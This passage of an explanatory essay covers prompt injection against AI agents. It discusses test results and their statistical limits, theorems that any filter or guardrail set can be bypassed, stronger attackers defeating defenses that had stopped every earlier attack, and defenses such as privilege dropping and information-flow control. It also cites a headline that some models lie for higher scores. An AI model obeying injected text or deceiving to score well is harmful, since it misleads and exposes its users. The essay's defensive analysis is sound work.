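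A separate filter can stop more attacks and still be less useful. In one test, a detector called PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE, but the agent behind it completed only 16% of its users' tasks. The detector threw out any document it flagged, including the information that the agent needed from it. (Where hostile documents are rare, the base-rate calculation for intrusion detectors also applies, and most of the flagged documents may be harmless.)

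### No successes in 129 scenarios

Anthropic also tested Opus 5 in a web browser, with ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios when the model used extended reasoning and in 15 when it did not. With a set of safeguards called auto mode, they succeeded in none. Auto mode scans incoming text for injected instructions, and a second classifier blocks actions that look dangerous.

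A rate of zero in the test does not mean a rate of zero in use. If attacks succeed in a share p of all such scenarios, the chance that 129 independent ones contain no success is (1 − p)¹²⁹. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) = 2.3%.

Any rate up to about 2.3% is therefore compatible with the result at 95% confidence. If there are no successes in n scenarios and n is large, this limit is close to 3/n, so Anthropic would need about 3,000 scenarios without a success to lower it to 0.1%.

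This calculation assumes that the scenarios are independent. If many of them test the same weakness, the 129 scenarios might provide only as much evidence as 40 independent ones, which would raise the limit to 7.2%. We also can't get a limit of 0.23% by treating the 1,290 attempts as independent trials, because all the successes in the computer-use test fell in one scenario.

Auto mode may reduce the risk a great deal if its two parts fail on different attacks. If each part misses one attack in ten and the misses are unrelated, only one attack in a hundred gets past both, but if both parts miss the same attacks, one in ten gets through. Anthropic designed the parts to fail independently, and they check different things, but an attacker has good reason to search for text that passes both.

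The limit of 2.3% also applies only to attacks like those in the test. In earlier computer-use tests, attacks on Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning had a success rate of 0%, even after 200 attempts. Anthropic then obtained a stronger attacker from Gray Swan, which succeeded against each model in 78.6% of the scenarios. A statistical limit calculated from the first test would not have applied to this new attacker.

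*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a similar case with another Anthropic product that uses auto mode. A commissioned test found no successful attacks in 72 scenarios, and an outside researcher then succeeded in roughly 60–80% of a small number of attempts. The two results can both be correct because the researcher's attempts were not a random sample from the 72 scenarios or from ordinary use.

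### Two impossibility results

Two recent theorems bear on the claim that any learned filter must let something through. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider a filter that checks each prompt before a language model receives it. They make these assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the model it guards and cannot inspect the model's internal workings.
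- It must let nearly all innocent prompts through, and there are many different innocent prompts.
- *Time-lock puzzles* exist, which are messages that anyone can seal quickly but nobody can open without a set amount of computation.

They conclude that there are language models that no such filter can protect, because an attacker can easily produce harmful prompts that the filter cannot tell from innocent ones.

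Ball and colleagues prove that such models exist, but grant that the one in their proof may be contrived. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a filter must fail for any model now in use. They argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial at first and later led to real thefts. The assumption about speed is realistic, since a filter as large as the model would double the computation needed for every answer.

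The second theorem is by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It states that if a model has a finite set of guardrails (rules meant to stop harmful output), some prompt will always make the model disregard them. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* describes the proof, which builds on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Like the claim about filters, the theorem presumably excludes a system that refuses everything.

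The two newer theorems do not depend on models making errors on new data. Both would hold even if a filter had a true error of zero on the mail that an office now receives. Ball and colleagues' filter fails because it has too little computing time, and unlimited training examples would not help. Vassilev's argument is about what a finite set of rules can cover. Only the theorem about spheres starts from an error rate, from which it derives how close the errors must be.

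A successful prompt may also be very hard to find. If one prompt in a trillion worked and an attacker sent a thousand random prompts a day, the search would take about 2.7 million years on average. Real attackers guide their searches, which can make them far quicker, as it did on the spheres, but how much this helps depends on the model. Vassilev's proof gives no method for finding the prompt. Help Net Security reports that he aims to make the search cost more than attackers can afford.

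So the claim about learned filters has some theoretical support, but neither theorem proves that a particular filter has a weakness somebody could find in practice. The evidence for such weaknesses comes from attacks.

### Residual risk or near-solution

People who look at the same test results disagree about how close developers are to solving prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is optimistic, but notes that the result of zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios depends on auto mode. In the browser test without safeguards, the share of attempts that succeeded fell quickly, from 31.5% against Opus 4.8 with extended reasoning to 3.7% against Opus 5. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says that OpenAI's latest models had also reached the limit of what the common tests could measure, and that OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find weaknesses those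 tests miss.

Newer models from other developers vary widely in how often attackers succeed against them. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives Gray Swan's results for attackers with 15 attempts, who succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Gray Swan has replaced the 28-scenario test on which Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0% with a new version, so we can't conclude from these figures whether Gemini 4 Argon is more or less resistant than Opus 5.

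The NCSC believes some risk will always remain. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" and said that a 1% attack success rate was still a meaningful risk. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem might never be fully solved.

A low success rate gives less protection when an attack is easy to repeat. One web page can show the same injected text to every agent that visits it. If 100,000 agents read the page and the success rate is 0.2%, the attacker gains control of about 200 of them without choosing a target. The published tests may exaggerate the danger in one respect, because their attackers can practise on the exact scenarios, which real attackers usually can't see.

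The optimistic view is reasonable for an agent whose mistakes are easy to undo. It is much harder to justify when one successful attack could empty a bank account, because the evidence comes from tests against particular attackers, and stronger attackers have already broken defenses that had stopped every attack in earlier tests.

### Limiting what a deceived model can do

David C therefore puts most weight on safeguards that do not depend on a language model. He recommends a rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The office would not let a stranger pay its invoices, so a model reading a stranger's email should not be able to pay them either. It could still summarise the email or draft a reply for an employee to check.

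Suppose an office's model reads 10,000 hostile emails a year, 0.2% of them cause it to make a payment, and each payment loses the office $5,000. The expected loss is $100,000 a year. Reducing the success rate to 0.02% with a better model would cut the expected loss to $10,000. If the model cannot make payments while it reads outside mail, the loss from such payments is zero, whatever the success rate.

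When an agent has to make payments, an ordinary program can check each one. The program might allow payments only to accounts on an approved list, and only up to a fixed amount. It compares the account number with the list and never reads the email, so nothing written in the email can make it accept an account that isn't listed. An attacker would have to change the list itself, so the model should not be able to edit it.

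Developers can apply the same idea to information with *information-flow control*, which labels each piece of data, for example as "confidential" or "from an outside source". A program then enforces fixed rules about where data with each label may go. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft has built such a system, FIDES, to block prompt injection in agents. One rule might stop an agent from sending anything confidential outside the office once it has read a stranger's email.

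These checks guarantee only what their rules cover. The approved list stops a payment to an unknown account but allows an unnecessary payment to a real supplier. No simple rule can determine whether a summary of an email is fair, so an attacker may still be able to distort the summary and mislead the employee who reads it. The restrictions also make the agent less useful because they can block tasks an office may want done, such as answering a customer's email using that customer's confidential records.

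Where no exact rule is possible, the office has to rely on the model, its filters and people who check the results. David C advises against using a language model if the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.
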